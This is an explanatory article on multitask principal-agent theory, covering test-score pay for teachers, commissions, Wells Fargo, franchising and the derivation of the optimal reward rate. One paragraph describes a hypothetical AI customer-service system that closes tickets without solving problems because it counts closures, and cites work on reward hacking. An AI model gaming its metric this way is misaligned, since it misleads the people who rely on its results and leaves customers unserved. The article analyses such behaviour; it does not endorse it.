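# Multitask principal-agent theory: how rewarding measured tasks diverts effort from unmeasured ones, and whether competing firms can afford weak incentives

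## What is the multitask problem?

Multitask principal-agent theory is a part of contract economics that explains why, when a job combines duties that are easy to measure with duties that are not, paying people for the measurable ones can leave an employer worse off. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduced it with a debate over teacher pay. Some reformers wanted to pay teachers according to their students' test scores, arguing that teachers would then work harder and take more interest in how their students did. Opponents replied that teachers would spend more time on the narrow basic skills in the exam and less on what it left out, such as encouraging curiosity and creative thinking or helping students to speak and write well. They argued that a fixed wage would be better than pay based only on the few parts of learning that can be measured.

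Holmström and Milgrom also cite a 1989 newspaper report about a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who had given her geography students test answers to improve her own performance rating. But the theory applies just as well to honest teachers, who must decide how to divide their limited hours.

Economists call the party that wants work done the principal and the party that does it the agent. Here the school is the principal and the teacher is the agent; elsewhere the agent may be a firm or a trained AI system. A measured task is one whose result helps determine the agent's reward. An unmeasured task is also valuable, but nobody can measure its result well enough to reward it.

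### The single-task model

Earlier theory mostly treated a job as one activity, called "effort". Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out the classic version in five steps. The principal and the agent sign a contract that ties pay to output. The agent chooses how hard to work, which the principal cannot see. Events beyond the agent's control then occur. Those events and the agent's effort together determine output. Finally, the principal pays the agent according to the contract.

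Pay is difficult to set because a poor result may come from laziness or bad luck. A constant wage protects the agent from bad luck but gives no reason to work hard. If the agent instead buys the business for a fixed fee and keeps everything it earns, they have full motivation to work but bear all the risk, and they are usually the person least able to bear it. An agent who dislikes risk will demand higher average pay for taking it on, so strong incentives cost the principal more. The best contract lies between these extremes. *Popular information* (2016), a background text for the Nobel Prize that Holmström shared with Oliver Hart, compares the problem to car insurance. Full cover would relieve drivers of every loss but might make them careless, so insurers leave them to pay part of the bill.

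The reward rate, often written as the Greek letter alpha, is the amount by which the agent's pay or score rises for each extra unit of measured result. A salesperson who earns $20 for each subscription has a reward rate of $20 per subscription. When the result is itself a sum of money, the rate ranges from zero, which means a fixed wage, to one, which means the agent keeps every extra dollar. In the single-task model, the best rate is lower when the agent dislikes risk more and when luck affects the result more. It is also lower when extra effort quickly becomes more burdensome, because the agent then responds less to the reward.

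Economists call this luck noise, meaning random error in a measure. A company's share price rises and falls with the whole economy, so tying managers' pay to it rewards them for booms and penalizes them for slumps that they did not cause. In 1979 Holmström and Steven Shavell independently showed that, in the single-task model, the contract should use any additional information that helps separate effort from luck, such as the share prices of similar firms.

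A constant rate gives people less reason to manipulate timing than a bonus for reaching a target does. Ann Bartel's *Multitasking at work*, published by IZA World of Labor, describes a software vendor whose commissions grew as a salesperson closed more deals within a quarter. Many deals closed on the last day of the quarter. Discounts ran above 35 percent at the start and end of the quarter, against less than 30 percent in the middle, and the lower prices lost the vendor 6 to 8 percent of its revenue. Under a constant rate, a salesperson gains nothing by moving a deal from one week to another.

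How well does the single-task model do against the facts? People certainly respond to pay. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the scientific survey behind the Nobel award, reports Edward Lazear's study of a car-glass company that switched from fixed pay to a payment per windshield. Output per worker rose by 44 percent. About half of the rise came from the effect of the incentive on the average worker, and the rest from more productive people choosing to work there. (Bartel adds that the quality of the installations fell, which the single-task model has no means of expressing.)

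The prediction about risk has weaker support. Some studies find that chief executives face stronger incentives where performance is easier to measure; others find the opposite or no relation. Evidence from franchising and sharecropping is just as mixed. This may be partly because people who mind risk least choose the riskiest work, which hides the trade-off in the data. One study of farm tenancies in Renaissance Italy supported the theory after accounting for which tenants grew which crops.

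### The puzzle of the fixed wage

A more basic difficulty was that the single-task model did not readily account for fixed pay, the most common contract. In its formula, the reward rate approaches zero only as the risk, or the agent's dislike of it, grows without bound. Yet most employees are on fixed pay, as Holmström (2016) remarked in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. This is true even in jobs where the employer has a good measure of performance.

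Holmström and Milgrom used fast food as an example. At the time, firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid the company a royalty of at most 10 percent of sales and so kept at least 90 cents of each extra dollar of sales. The manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. The restaurants were otherwise very similar, so noise in the sales figures can hardly explain this difference in incentives. Economists call the franchisee's incentives high-powered, meaning that the reward rate is high, and the salaried manager's low-powered. A fixed wage is the limiting case, with a reward rate of zero. The economist Oliver Williamson had already observed that firms tend to give their employees low-powered incentives, while independent contractors work under high-powered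 ones.

Home remodeling posed the same puzzle. Delays are frequent and can make a household miserable, and a completion date is easy to check. Yet remodeling contracts seldom reward the builder for finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do. Holmström and Milgrom argue that homeowners also want courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, which they cannot measure, and that a builder hurrying to earn a bonus would skimp on these. Commercial buildings are more standardized, so their buyers can specify and monitor quality while rewarding speed. The example illustrates the argument but does not prove it, because homeowners also often change the design partway through, which would nullify a clause about the date. Holmström and Milgrom concede in a footnote that this is a plausible alternative explanation.

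### What pay does when a job has several duties

When a job has more than one duty, pay directs the agent's attention among the duties as well as motivating the agent and dividing the risk. A teacher who spends an hour on test practice has one hour less for essays, and being tired makes the next hour of any work harder. Economists use the term effort substitution when more effort on one task makes effort on another harder, so that rewarding the first draws effort away from the second. Holmström and Milgrom proved that, under certain conditions, the best reward rate is zero even if the available measure is perfectly accurate.

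In the single-task model, a principal should use every informative measure of the agent's work. But when a job has several duties, the principal may do better to ignore a good measure, because paying on it would draw effort away from the other duties. The principal can also encourage work that nobody can measure by weakening the incentives for work that is measured. For example, a school that cannot pay teachers for encouraging curiosity can still get more of it by paying them less for test scores.

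Universities are a current example. HEPI's *When university metrics backfire* (2026), a commentary on how British universities assess academics, argues that promotion systems may steer academics toward visible, countable work, even when other contributions are equally valuable. The research behind it found academics arranging their publication portfolios, fitting their topics to what they believed journals wanted, and working on their teaching indicators. Some did so to survive in a demanding system.

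A fixed wage would be a poor remedy if people did nothing without a reward, so Holmström and Milgrom assume that a worker may enjoy working up to some limit and needs incentives only beyond it. This willingness to do a task without a reward for it is called intrinsic motivation. For example, a teacher might stay after class, unpaid and unobserved, to discuss a student's short story. The case for weak incentives depends heavily on this assumption, because if teachers have no such willingness, removing the reward for test scores will reduce test preparation without producing any discussion of short stories. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) builds on this point with a model in which a board may gain from hiring a manager who personally cares about the worse-measured side of the business.

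Even when luck plays no part, a measure can be distorted, meaning that what raises it differs from what the principal values. Until 1992 the American retailer Sears paid the mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profits on repairs that customers authorized, and mechanics misled customers into authorizing repairs they did not need. Even if the profit figures were accurate, they rose with work that was worthless to the customer and became dangerous to Sears once the California authorities prepared to close the shops.

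A performance measure can have little noise, or correlate closely with what the firm values, and still reward the wrong actions. Gibbons gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price. The two may be closely correlated because the business cycle moves both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the share price also reflects long-run ones, so a large bonus on earnings gives a manager strong reason to neglect the long run. Following work by George Baker, Gibbons concludes that alignment, meaning whether rewarding the measure encourages the right actions, matters more than noise.

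Firms now also train or tune AI systems to raise measures such as sales, clicks or cases closed. A measure used this way is an AI-optimized metric. An engineering blog post, tianpan.co's *The Agent Optimized Exactly What You Measured* (2026), gives the example of a customer-service system that closes a support ticket without solving the customer's problem, because its objective counts closed tickets. The post documents no particular incident. An AI system earns no wage, so the nearest counterpart to the reward rate is optimization pressure, meaning how hard training or selection pushes the system toward a higher score. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the 1991 model directly to such systems.

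### How the theory differs from Goodhart's law

The multitask problem resembles Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart made the narrower claim that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The name now covers much more, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that share it.

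A measure can fail to track its goal even when no agent is responding to a reward. If an employer hires the highest scorers on an imperfect test, some of them will have been lucky, so as a group they will be less able than their scores suggest, though nobody has shifted any effort. A relationship may also hold over the ordinary range and fail at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Or the person in charge may act on the measure itself and break its link with the goal, like a teacher who changes the grades.

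The remaining mechanism involves other people with their own aims, and it comes closest to the multitask problem. An article from the University of Bonn (2023) describes a city that paid rat catchers for each tail they delivered. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, presumably left alive to breed, and some residents set up rat farms. The article summarizes *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023), a paper that looks for a common principle behind such failures in fields from education to ecology. The article adds that a measure under pressure does not necessarily become useless.

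Multitask theory is narrower and more specific than the adage. It attributes the problem to agents with limited effort shifting that effort toward the rewarded task. This can happen even if the measure doesn't deteriorate. Test scores may still reflect basic skills quite accurately while curiosity and writing, which the tests never covered, suffer.

The theory also describes conditions under which rewarding one task does not divert effort from the other. If effort on one task does not change the cost of effort on the other, and the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the principal can set each reward separately, as in the single-task model. If the tasks help each other, as when teaching the basics well makes it easier to teach independent thinking, then rewarding test scores encourages the unmeasured work too, which is a reason to set a higher rate. An employer may be able to avoid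 the problem by giving the two tasks to different people. Researchers can check whether these conditions hold in a particular workplace, so the theory can be tested.

Researchers have also given Goodhart's law mathematical form. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that the damage from pursuing a metric depends on the distributions of the goal and of the discrepancy between goal and metric, and especially on how often extreme discrepancies occur. Multitask theory instead models an agent's choice between tasks, so it can guide the principal who sets the pay.

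The first question for that principal is when weak incentives are right and how low the reward rate should be, given what the agent would do unpaid and how strongly the tasks compete for the agent's effort. Most principals have competitors, so the second question is whether a firm can keep its own incentives weak and still compete if a rival offers the same workers larger bonuses, or uses AI to push sales and clicks as high as they will go.

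## Why does a strong reward for one task reduce effort on another?

A salesperson may have to both sell the firm's products and give customers good advice. The firm can count sales exactly. Good advice builds the firm's reputation but is hard to measure. Holmström pointed out in his Nobel lecture that customer feedback is biased, because people report bad experiences more often than good ones and some important customers have no time to respond. When the firm sets a commission on sales, it therefore has to consider how the commission will affect the advice.

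### The linear model

The salesperson puts effort m into the measured task, selling, and effort u into the unmeasured task, advising. Recorded sales, x, equal m plus a random error that averages zero. The firm pays

pay = αx + β

where α is the reward rate and β is a fixed salary.

In the simplest single-task model, a fixed wage with a very harsh punishment for results below an extremely low threshold works better than a constant rate. The economist James Mirrlees showed in 1975 that if the agent chooses effort only once and the errors follow a bell curve, the principal can use such a contract to get as close as it likes to the ideal outcome. Results that bad would be overwhelming evidence of slacking, so a hard-working agent would almost never be punished. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. Real agents see their results come in over time, so they could relax once they were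 safely above the threshold.

In 1987 Holmström and Milgrom proved that if the agent can adjust effort continuously in this way, and the agent's attitude to risk does not change with wealth, the best contract pays a constant rate on the final total. The agent then works at a steady pace, so a single choice of effort describes the whole period. Holmström and Milgrom consider the model best suited to commissions and piece rates over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year.

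Let B(m, u) be the value of the work to the firm and C(m, u) its cost to the salesperson, both in money. The cost includes tiredness and lost leisure, minus any enjoyment of the work. The salesperson's gain from the job is then

αm + β − C(m, u) − ½rα²s²

The last term is the risk premium, the extra average pay that would compensate the salesperson for an uncertain income. Here r stands for how strongly they dislike risk, and s² is the variance of the error in the sales figure, a standard measure of noise. Doubling the reward rate quadruples the risk premium. The firm, which the model takes to be indifferent to risk, gains

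B(m, u) − αm − β

Adding the two gains gives the joint surplus:

B(m, u) − C(m, u) − ½rα²s²

The commission and the salary cancel out of the joint surplus because they only move money from the firm to the salesperson. The firm has to offer a job at least as good as the salesperson's next best alternative, but it can do that by adjusting the salary, so it does best to choose the reward rate that maximizes the joint surplus.

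The firm cannot see effort, so it can only set the rate, α, and let the salesperson choose how much to sell and advise. The salesperson sells more until one more unit of selling would cost them as much as it earns. Advice earns them nothing, so they stop advising when they would no longer enjoy doing more. In symbols, C₁ = α and C₂ = 0, where C₁ and C₂ are the costs to the salesperson of one more unit of selling and of advising.

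These two conditions explain why a reward for selling reduces advice. If the firm raises α, the salesperson sells more. When the tasks are substitutes, selling more makes each additional bit of advice more tiring. Some advice that was barely worth giving for its own sake no longer is, so the salesperson stops giving it, even if they care about customers as much as before.

### The formula for the best reward rate

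How much advice the firm loses depends on how the costs of the two tasks to the salesperson interact. Economists write C₁₂ for the amount by which one more unit of selling raises the cost of a further unit of advice. It is positive when the tasks are substitutes. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly the cost of a further unit of selling or advice, respectively, rises as the salesperson does more of that task. For every extra unit of selling, the salesperson gives C₁₂/C₂₂ fewer units of advice.

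Suppose the firm raises the rate just enough to get one more small unit of selling. It gains B₁, the value of that unit, and loses B₂C₁₂/C₂₂, the value of the advice that the salesperson no longer gives. The salesperson bears an extra cost of α, and saves nothing by giving less advice, because the last bit of advice cost them nothing on balance. The risk premium also rises, by αrs² times the increase in the rate, which has to be C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂. At the best rate, the gain and the costs are equal:

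B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ = α + αrs²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)

Solving for α gives the formula of Holmström and Milgrom for the case in which nobody can measure the second task:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rs²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The top line is the value of one more unit of selling minus the value of the advice it displaces. If a unit of selling is worth $100 and displaces half a unit of advice worth $80 per unit, the top line is $100 − $40 = $60.

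The denominator adjusts for risk. It equals one when the sales figure has no noise or the salesperson does not mind risk, and the best rate then equals the numerator. Otherwise it grows with the noise, with the salesperson's dislike of risk, and with C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, which is how quickly selling becomes more burdensome once the salesperson has readjusted their advice. If that happens quickly, the firm must raise the rate a lot to get a little more selling, which exposes the salesperson to a lot of extra risk.

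When C₁₂ is zero, the advice drops out and the formula becomes the single-task one, B₁/(1 + rs²C₁₁). Substitution between the tasks reduces the numerator, which lowers the best rate. It also reduces the denominator, because the salesperson responds more to the reward when they can take effort from advising instead of working longer, and this raises the best rate somewhat. With no noise, only the first effect remains.

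The salesperson's cost of effort determines whether the two tasks compete. Sales and advice may be worth more to a firm together than apart, but that alone does not stop a commission from diverting effort. It affects the formula only through the values B₁ and B₂.

### A worked example

Let the salesperson's cost of effort be m²/2 + u²/2 + 0.5mu, where m is effort on selling, u is effort on advice, and the last term makes the two tasks substitutes. The salesperson is intrinsically motivated to give advice and values each unit of it at 0.5. A unit of selling is worth 1 to the firm and a unit of advice is worth U. There is no noise, so risk plays no part.

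The salesperson sells until α = m + 0.5u and advises until 0.5 = u + 0.5m. Solving the two equations together gives

m = (α − 0.25)/0.75

u = (0.5 − 0.5α)/0.75

for reward rates between 0.25 and 1. At any rate below 0.25, the salesperson does no selling at all and puts 0.5 into advice. At a rate of 1, they give no advice.

Each extra unit of selling displaces half a unit of advice, so the best rate is α = 1 − 0.5U. If advice has no value to the firm (U = 0), the salesperson should keep the full value of each sale. If a unit of advice is worth as much as a unit of selling (U = 1), the best rate is 0.5. In the results below for U = 1, "burden" means the cost of effort minus the enjoyment of giving advice.

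| Reward rate (α) | Selling (m) | Advice (u) | Value to the firm | Burden on the salesperson | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed wage) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | −0.125 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.833 | 0.208 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the rate rises from 0.5 to 1, the salesperson's total effort rises by half, but the joint surplus, which is the value created minus the cost of the effort, falls by a quarter. The firm bears the loss because it has to compensate the salesperson for a more tiring and less enjoyable job.

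The firm might not notice this, because the value of the work itself rises with the rate, from 0.667 to 1. A manager who looked only at results would conclude that the stronger incentive was working. The value of the work would fall only if a unit of advice were worth more than twice as much as a unit of selling.

When the salesperson also gives advice, the rate should be below 1, the full rate that would be right for a job that consisted only of selling. Holmström explains that a slight cut from the full rate barely reduces the surplus from selling. At that rate, the last unit of selling is worth 1 to the firm and costs the salesperson 1, so the two lose nothing overall by giving it up. The salesperson then gives a little more advice, which is worth far more to the firm than it costs the salesperson. In the example, cutting the rate from 1 to 0.9 raises the joint surplus from 0.5 to 0.56.

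A weak reward recovers only part of what the firm loses because it can't measure advice. If the firm could measure both tasks perfectly, it would pay 1 for each, and the salesperson would choose m = 0.33 and u = 1.33. The joint surplus would be 1.17, compared with 0.667 under the best contract based on sales alone.

The firm may also have a rough measure of advice, such as a customer survey. Suppose the survey is noisy enough that r times its variance equals 1. The best rates are then 0.75 on sales and 0.5 on survey scores, and the joint surplus is 0.92. As the measure of advice goes from perfect to rough to useless, the best rate on sales falls from 1 to 0.75 to 0.5, even though the firm measures sales perfectly in all three cases. The general form of the 1991 result is that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes with it for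 the agent's effort.

### How much depends on unpaid work

The best commission rate is 0.5 only if the salesperson likes giving advice enough to do some of it without pay. If they lacked that motivation, they would give no advice at any commission rate, so lowering the rate would not lead to more advice and the best rate would be 1.

Between these cases, the best rate changes abruptly. It stays at 0.5 if intrinsic motivation falls from 0.5 to 0.4, because each unit of selling still displaces half a unit of advice. But if motivation falls below about 0.37, the salesperson gives so little advice that the firm does better by giving up on advice and paying the full rate for sales. Two firms with the same products and measures could therefore be right to pay very different commissions if one firm's employees cared slightly more about their customers.

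Holmström and Milgrom explain in a footnote that earlier theory could ignore the work an agent would do without a reward, because with a single task the amount of that work doesn't affect the best contract. With several tasks it can matter a great deal, because it determines how much unmeasured work a strong reward can displace.

### When a fixed wage is best

The formula usually calls for a weaker reward rather than none, so a fixed wage needs a further explanation. A unit of selling may displace advice that is worth more than the sale itself. The formula's numerator is then negative, which means the firm should in principle fine the salesperson for every sale. But the fine would achieve nothing if the salesperson could leave sales unrecorded. Holmström and Milgrom use this argument to show that a reward rate of zero can be best for a useful task that the principal can measure perfectly.

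In the example, a fixed wage becomes best somewhat sooner, once a unit of advice is worth at least 1.5 times as much as a unit of selling. The formula then gives a rate of 0.25 or less, which is too low to get the salesperson to do any selling.

Noise can also make the best rate drop suddenly to zero. While the salesperson is giving advice, even the first unit of selling costs them 0.25, so a commission below that level would make their income uncertain without producing any sales. With U = 1 again, the best rate falls smoothly from 0.5 as the sales figure becomes noisier, reaching 0.375 when rs² is about 0.44. Beyond that point a fixed wage gives a larger surplus than any commission, so the best rate drops to zero. Holmström and Milgrom describe this as a fixed cost of providing incentives, and note that its size depends on what else the agent is doing.

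The formula applies only if the best contract has the agent doing some of both tasks. When rs² is 1, the formula still gives a rate of 0.29, which yields a joint surplus of 0.595, but a fixed wage would yield 0.625.

The best-known argument for a fixed wage is Proposition 1 of the 1991 paper, which concerns the home-remodeling contractor, whose speed the homeowner can measure but whose care they cannot. The proposition states that the best linear contract pays a fixed sum with no reward for speed, even if the builder does not mind risk at all. It rests on these assumptions:

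- The builder's cost depends only on total effort, m + u, so an hour moves freely from one task to the other.
- The unmeasured task is essential: if the builder puts no effort into it, the job is worth nothing to the homeowner, however quickly the builder finishes.
- The builder is willing to work up to some total, T, without any reward. Up to T, further work is pleasant or at least harmless, and beyond it further work is a burden.

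The proof compares three kinds of contract. In the first, the reward rate is zero, and the builder works for a total of T and does not mind how that total is divided between speed and care. Holmström and Milgrom assume that the builder then follows the homeowner's wishes. The homeowner asks for the most valuable mix, which is worth some positive amount, and the builder's cost is as low as it can be.

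Any positive rate, however small, pays the builder for hours spent on speed but not for hours spent on care. Both are equally tiring, so the builder puts every hour into speed. Since care is essential, the job is now worth nothing. The work is at least as tiring as before, so the joint surplus is smaller than under the fixed wage, and any risk reduces it further.

With a negative rate, the builder spends no time on the measured task and works less than T in total. The homeowner would do better if the builder spent the full T on care, which a fixed wage allows. So no positive or negative rate can beat zero. The argument holds whether or not the builder dislikes risk.

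Suppose a builder is happy to work 40 hours. Under a fixed price, the homeowner might ask for 25 hours on progress and 15 on care. A bonus of one cent for finishing early would move all 40 hours to progress. Nobody behaves quite like this. The extreme response comes from assuming that hours on the two tasks are perfectly interchangeable to the agent, so the agent will do both only if both pay the same. Since the unmeasured task pays nothing, the measured one must also pay nothing if the agent is to do both.

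If the tasks compete less than perfectly, as in the salesperson example, a small reward shifts only a little effort, and the best rate is often above zero. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge this in a footnote to a related result, where they say that with a general quadratic cost function an employee's commission would not necessarily be zero, though it would always be lower than an independent contractor's.

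A fixed wage can also be best when the unmeasured task is not essential. In a related result, employees produce output and look after their employer's equipment or goodwill, and the values of the two tasks add up. A fixed wage is best if the effort employees would give without incentive pay, divided well between the tasks, creates at least as much surplus as either task could create alone. If output alone could create more, the employer may prefer to reward it strongly and accept that employees will neglect the equipment or goodwill.

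The assumption about unpaid work is the hardest to relax, because a builder on a fixed price would do nothing if T were zero. The case for an exactly fixed wage therefore depends on quite special conditions. Justifying a weaker reward requires only that the tasks compete and that the agent would do some of the unmeasured work unpaid.

### When a stronger reward helps both tasks

The result reverses if the tasks are complements, meaning that doing one makes the other easier. For example, a salesperson who studies the products to sell them may find it easier to advise customers well. In the formula, C₁₂ is then negative, so the top line adds the value of extra advice instead of subtracting the value of lost advice.

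The example shows this effect if the last term of the salesperson's cost changes from +0.5mu to −0.5mu and everything else stays the same. With U = 1, a reward rate of 0.5 gives one unit each of selling and advice. A rate of 1 gives 1.67 units of selling and 1.33 of advice, and a rate of 1.5 gives 2.33 of selling and 1.67 of advice. Each increase in the reward rate produces more advice, although the firm still pays nothing for it.

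The best rate is now 1 + 0.5U, or 1.5, so the firm should pay the salesperson more for each sale than the sale itself is worth. It loses money on the commission but gains more from the extra advice the commission encourages, and it can recover the commission by paying a lower salary. If the cost had no mu term, the best rate would be 1 and the salesperson would give the same amount of advice whatever the commission.

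A principal therefore needs to know how the tasks interact before deciding whether to weaken a reward. Holmström and Milgrom's formula covers both tasks that compete and tasks that help each other, so the teachers' dispute over test scores can be settled only with evidence about which case applies to teaching.

Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, studied cases such as a manager who oversees several projects, which may be complements or substitutes. They found that the agent can concentrate too much effort on some tasks and then take too little risk. They also describe the best incentive schemes in their model as generally "fragile", meaning vulnerable to small changes in conditions.

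### Distorted measures

In the salesperson example, the sales figure was accurate and every sale was worth having. Strong rewards can also fail because the measure is distorted, as repair profits were at Sears. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that a contract that rewards something other than the principal's objective generally does not lead the agent to make the best choices, even if the agent does not mind risk. How well such a contract works depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

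Holmström expresses the point as a choice between two activities. Suppose a bank employee can increase the number of new accounts either by finding customers who want them or by opening accounts that nobody will use. Both activities raise the count equally, but only the first is worth anything to the bank. Let each unit of genuine selling be worth 1, and let the employee's total cost be half the square of the effort on the first activity plus half the square of the effort on the second.

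At a reward rate of α, the employee puts α units of effort into each activity. The genuine accounts are worth α and the total cost of effort is α², so the joint surplus is α − α². The surplus is highest at a rate of 0.5, where it equals 0.25. At a rate of 1, the surplus is zero because the bank gets accounts worth 1 but has to compensate the employee for effort that cost 1, half of which went into useless accounts.

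In this example, the higher rate led the employee to do more of both genuine and useless selling, so no effort moved from one to the other. The best rate is still only half the value of a genuine account, because part of every payment rewards useless selling. Under the single-task theory, the best rate would be the full value, because the count contains no random error and the employee does not mind risk.

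Holmström connects this model with the scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo. Branch managers there had strong incentives to sell existing customers more products, and the bank measured their performance daily. As it tightened the sales targets, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank only about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and lost far more from the damage to its reputation. Thousands of employees also lost their jobs.

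In Baker's model, the agent learns something about the circumstances before acting that the principal does not know. For example, a salesperson may be able to tell which customers will regret a purchase, while the firm sees only that they bought. The salesperson is rewarded equally for every sale, although only sales to satisfied customers benefit the firm in the long run. Holmström and Milgrom point out that this is mathematically the same as a job with several tasks, because effort in each situation can count as a separate task.

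When the agent does not mind risk, the usual remedy is to sell them the whole business. Holmström and Milgrom note that this fails when nobody can observe the value of the work well enough to write it into a contract. The firm can then only reward performance on the measures it has, and the best reward rate depends on how much of the effort it encourages is useful.

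## What can a principal do besides weakening the reward?

In the salesperson example, the best commission on sales alone gave a joint surplus of 0.667, compared with 1.17 if the firm could also measure advice. Weakening the reward therefore leaves much of the loss in place. Holmström and Milgrom point out that a principal can change the job as well as the pay.

### Splitting the job

If one teacher taught basic skills and another taught essay writing, a school could pay the first for test scores without drawing effort away from the essays. Holmström and Milgrom analyze this remedy with two identical workers and a large number of small tasks. In their model, the employer can measure every task, but some much less accurately than others, and how tired a worker gets depends only on their total effort.

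Workers in this model put their effort wherever it pays best, so an employer who wants several tasks from one person must pay the same rate for effort on each. When a job mixes well-measured and badly measured tasks, a high rate exposes the worker to luck in the noisy measures, while a low rate makes little use of the accurate ones. According to Proposition 6, the employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to the other, with weak ones. Under Proposition 7, this unequal treatment is best even though the workers are identical, and the worker with the badly measured tasks should have the less strenuous job.

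Under Proposition 5, two workers should never share responsibility for a task. To motivate both, the employer would have to tie both incomes to the same performance measure, which depends partly on luck, and so would have to pay each worker for bearing the same risk.

Holmström and Milgrom concede that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to divide up work. A machinist on piece rates can always work faster by taking less care, and nobody else can supply that care. Variety may also make work less tiring, as it does in the salesperson example. There, two people who both sell and advise at the best commission produce a joint surplus of 1.33, compared with 1.125 if one only sells, at the full commission, and the other only advises, on a fixed wage.

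Splitting a job can also remove a worker's reason to use what they know for the employer's benefit. *A Structural Model of a Multitasking Salesforce* examines a microfinance lender whose salespeople both find borrowers and collect repayments. The model's estimates imply that specialization would hurt the lender, even though some salespeople were better at finding borrowers and others at collecting. Someone who never has to collect a loan has little reason to turn down a bad one. The salespeople who were good at finding borrowers used their private knowledge of customers in ways that left the lender with worse risks, and this harm outweighed the gain in efficiency.

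A principal can sometimes automate one of the tasks. *Automation Enables Specialization* describes a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan goods and collect payment. When they scanned faster, they took longer to collect payment, which is consistent with effort substitution. The results support the idea that automating one task leads workers to put more effort into the others.

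When a manager divides a single budget between two goals, the work can't be split into two jobs because there is only one decision to make. For this case, *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* proposes choosing a manager whose preferences differ from the board's. A board that can measure profit well but social impact badly can hire somebody who cares more about impact than it does, and then reward profit strongly, because the manager will still protect impact. This may explain why some organizations with a social mission still pay their leaders for financial results. However, a manager who cares too much about impact will spend more on it than it is worth to the board.

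### Forbidding competing activities

Many offices forbid personal telephone calls during business hours. A rule that limited calls to 2 percent of working time would be gentler, but much harder to enforce. Holmström and Milgrom therefore consider an employer that can allow or forbid each private activity but cannot control how long a worker spends on the ones it allows. The employer benefits from allowing them because a worker who values the freedom will accept a lower salary.

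Suppose an hour of work is worth $40 to the employer. A private activity is worth $60 an hour to the worker at first, and its value falls steadily by $10 for each hour spent on it. The worker continues until the activity is worth no more than the incentive pay they could earn by working.

If incentive pay is $30 an hour, the worker spends three hours on the activity. Those hours are worth $135 to the worker and cost the employer $120 in lost work, so the employer should allow it. If incentive pay is only $10 an hour, the worker spends five hours on it. They are worth $175 but cost $200, so the employer should forbid it.

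Proposition 3 generalizes the example. The worker should have more freedom when the reward rate in the main job is higher. In Proposition 4 the employer also chooses the rate. When performance becomes harder to measure, the best rate falls, and the employer should forbid more activities. A salesperson on commission may therefore run errands during business hours, while a clerk on a fixed wage may not. The same reasoning predicts that people who work from home, where rules are hard to enforce, will have more of their pay tied to performance.

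On this view, a bureaucracy's rigid rules can be a sensible response to poor measurement. An organization that cannot reward good work can still prevent some of the things employees might do instead, such as colluding with each other or lobbying superiors for favors.

Rules of this kind also prevent some activities that are worth more than the work they displace. The employer may even do best to forbid the more valuable of two private activities, if workers would spend too long on it. A ban on outside activities also doesn't settle how workers divide their time within the job. A firm can stop its salespeople from working for someone else, but it can't get them to give more advice by forbidding them to sell.

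### Changing who owns the long-run asset

A salesperson who owned their customer list would lose future sales by giving bad advice, because disappointed customers would not return. Proposition 2 of the 1991 paper compares such an independent contractor with an employee. Each produces output, which the principal can measure, and affects an asset's long-run value, which nobody can measure well. The asset could be a machine or customer goodwill.

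When the firm owns the asset, an employee's reward for output should be weak or zero so that the employee takes care of the asset. A worker who owns the asset may protect it too carefully and produce too little, so the contract needs a strong reward for output.

The salesperson example shows how large the change can be. Suppose the salesperson now owns the goodwill, and each unit of advice adds 1 to its value. At a commission of 0.5, which was best when the salesperson was an employee, they do no selling and give 1.5 units of advice. They begin to sell only when the commission exceeds 0.75. At a commission of 1, they choose the ideal mix of selling and advice, and the joint surplus reaches 1.17 even though nobody has measured the advice.

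But the value of goodwill also depends on luck, and the salesperson now bears that risk. If the product of their risk aversion, r, and the variance of the goodwill is greater than 1, the risk premium is larger than the gain, and employment at the lower commission is better. In the general result, too, employment becomes more attractive when the worker is more risk-averse, or when output or the value of the asset is noisier.

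Holmström and Milgrom use this result to explain the contrast in fast food. A franchisee, who keeps most of each extra dollar of sales, also has a stake in the restaurant's long-run value. A salaried manager has no such stake, so a large bonus on sales would tempt them to neglect that value. But franchising protects only the value of the individual restaurant. If a bad meal turns a traveler against the whole chain, the other restaurants bear part of the loss.

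The evidence on sales forces comes from the electronic components industry, where many manufacturers used their own employees in some districts and independent representatives in others. According to Holmström and Milgrom, the best predictor of an in-house sales force was the difficulty of measuring each person's sales, for example because people sold in teams. In-house sales forces were also more common where tasks other than selling, such as promoting new products, mattered more.

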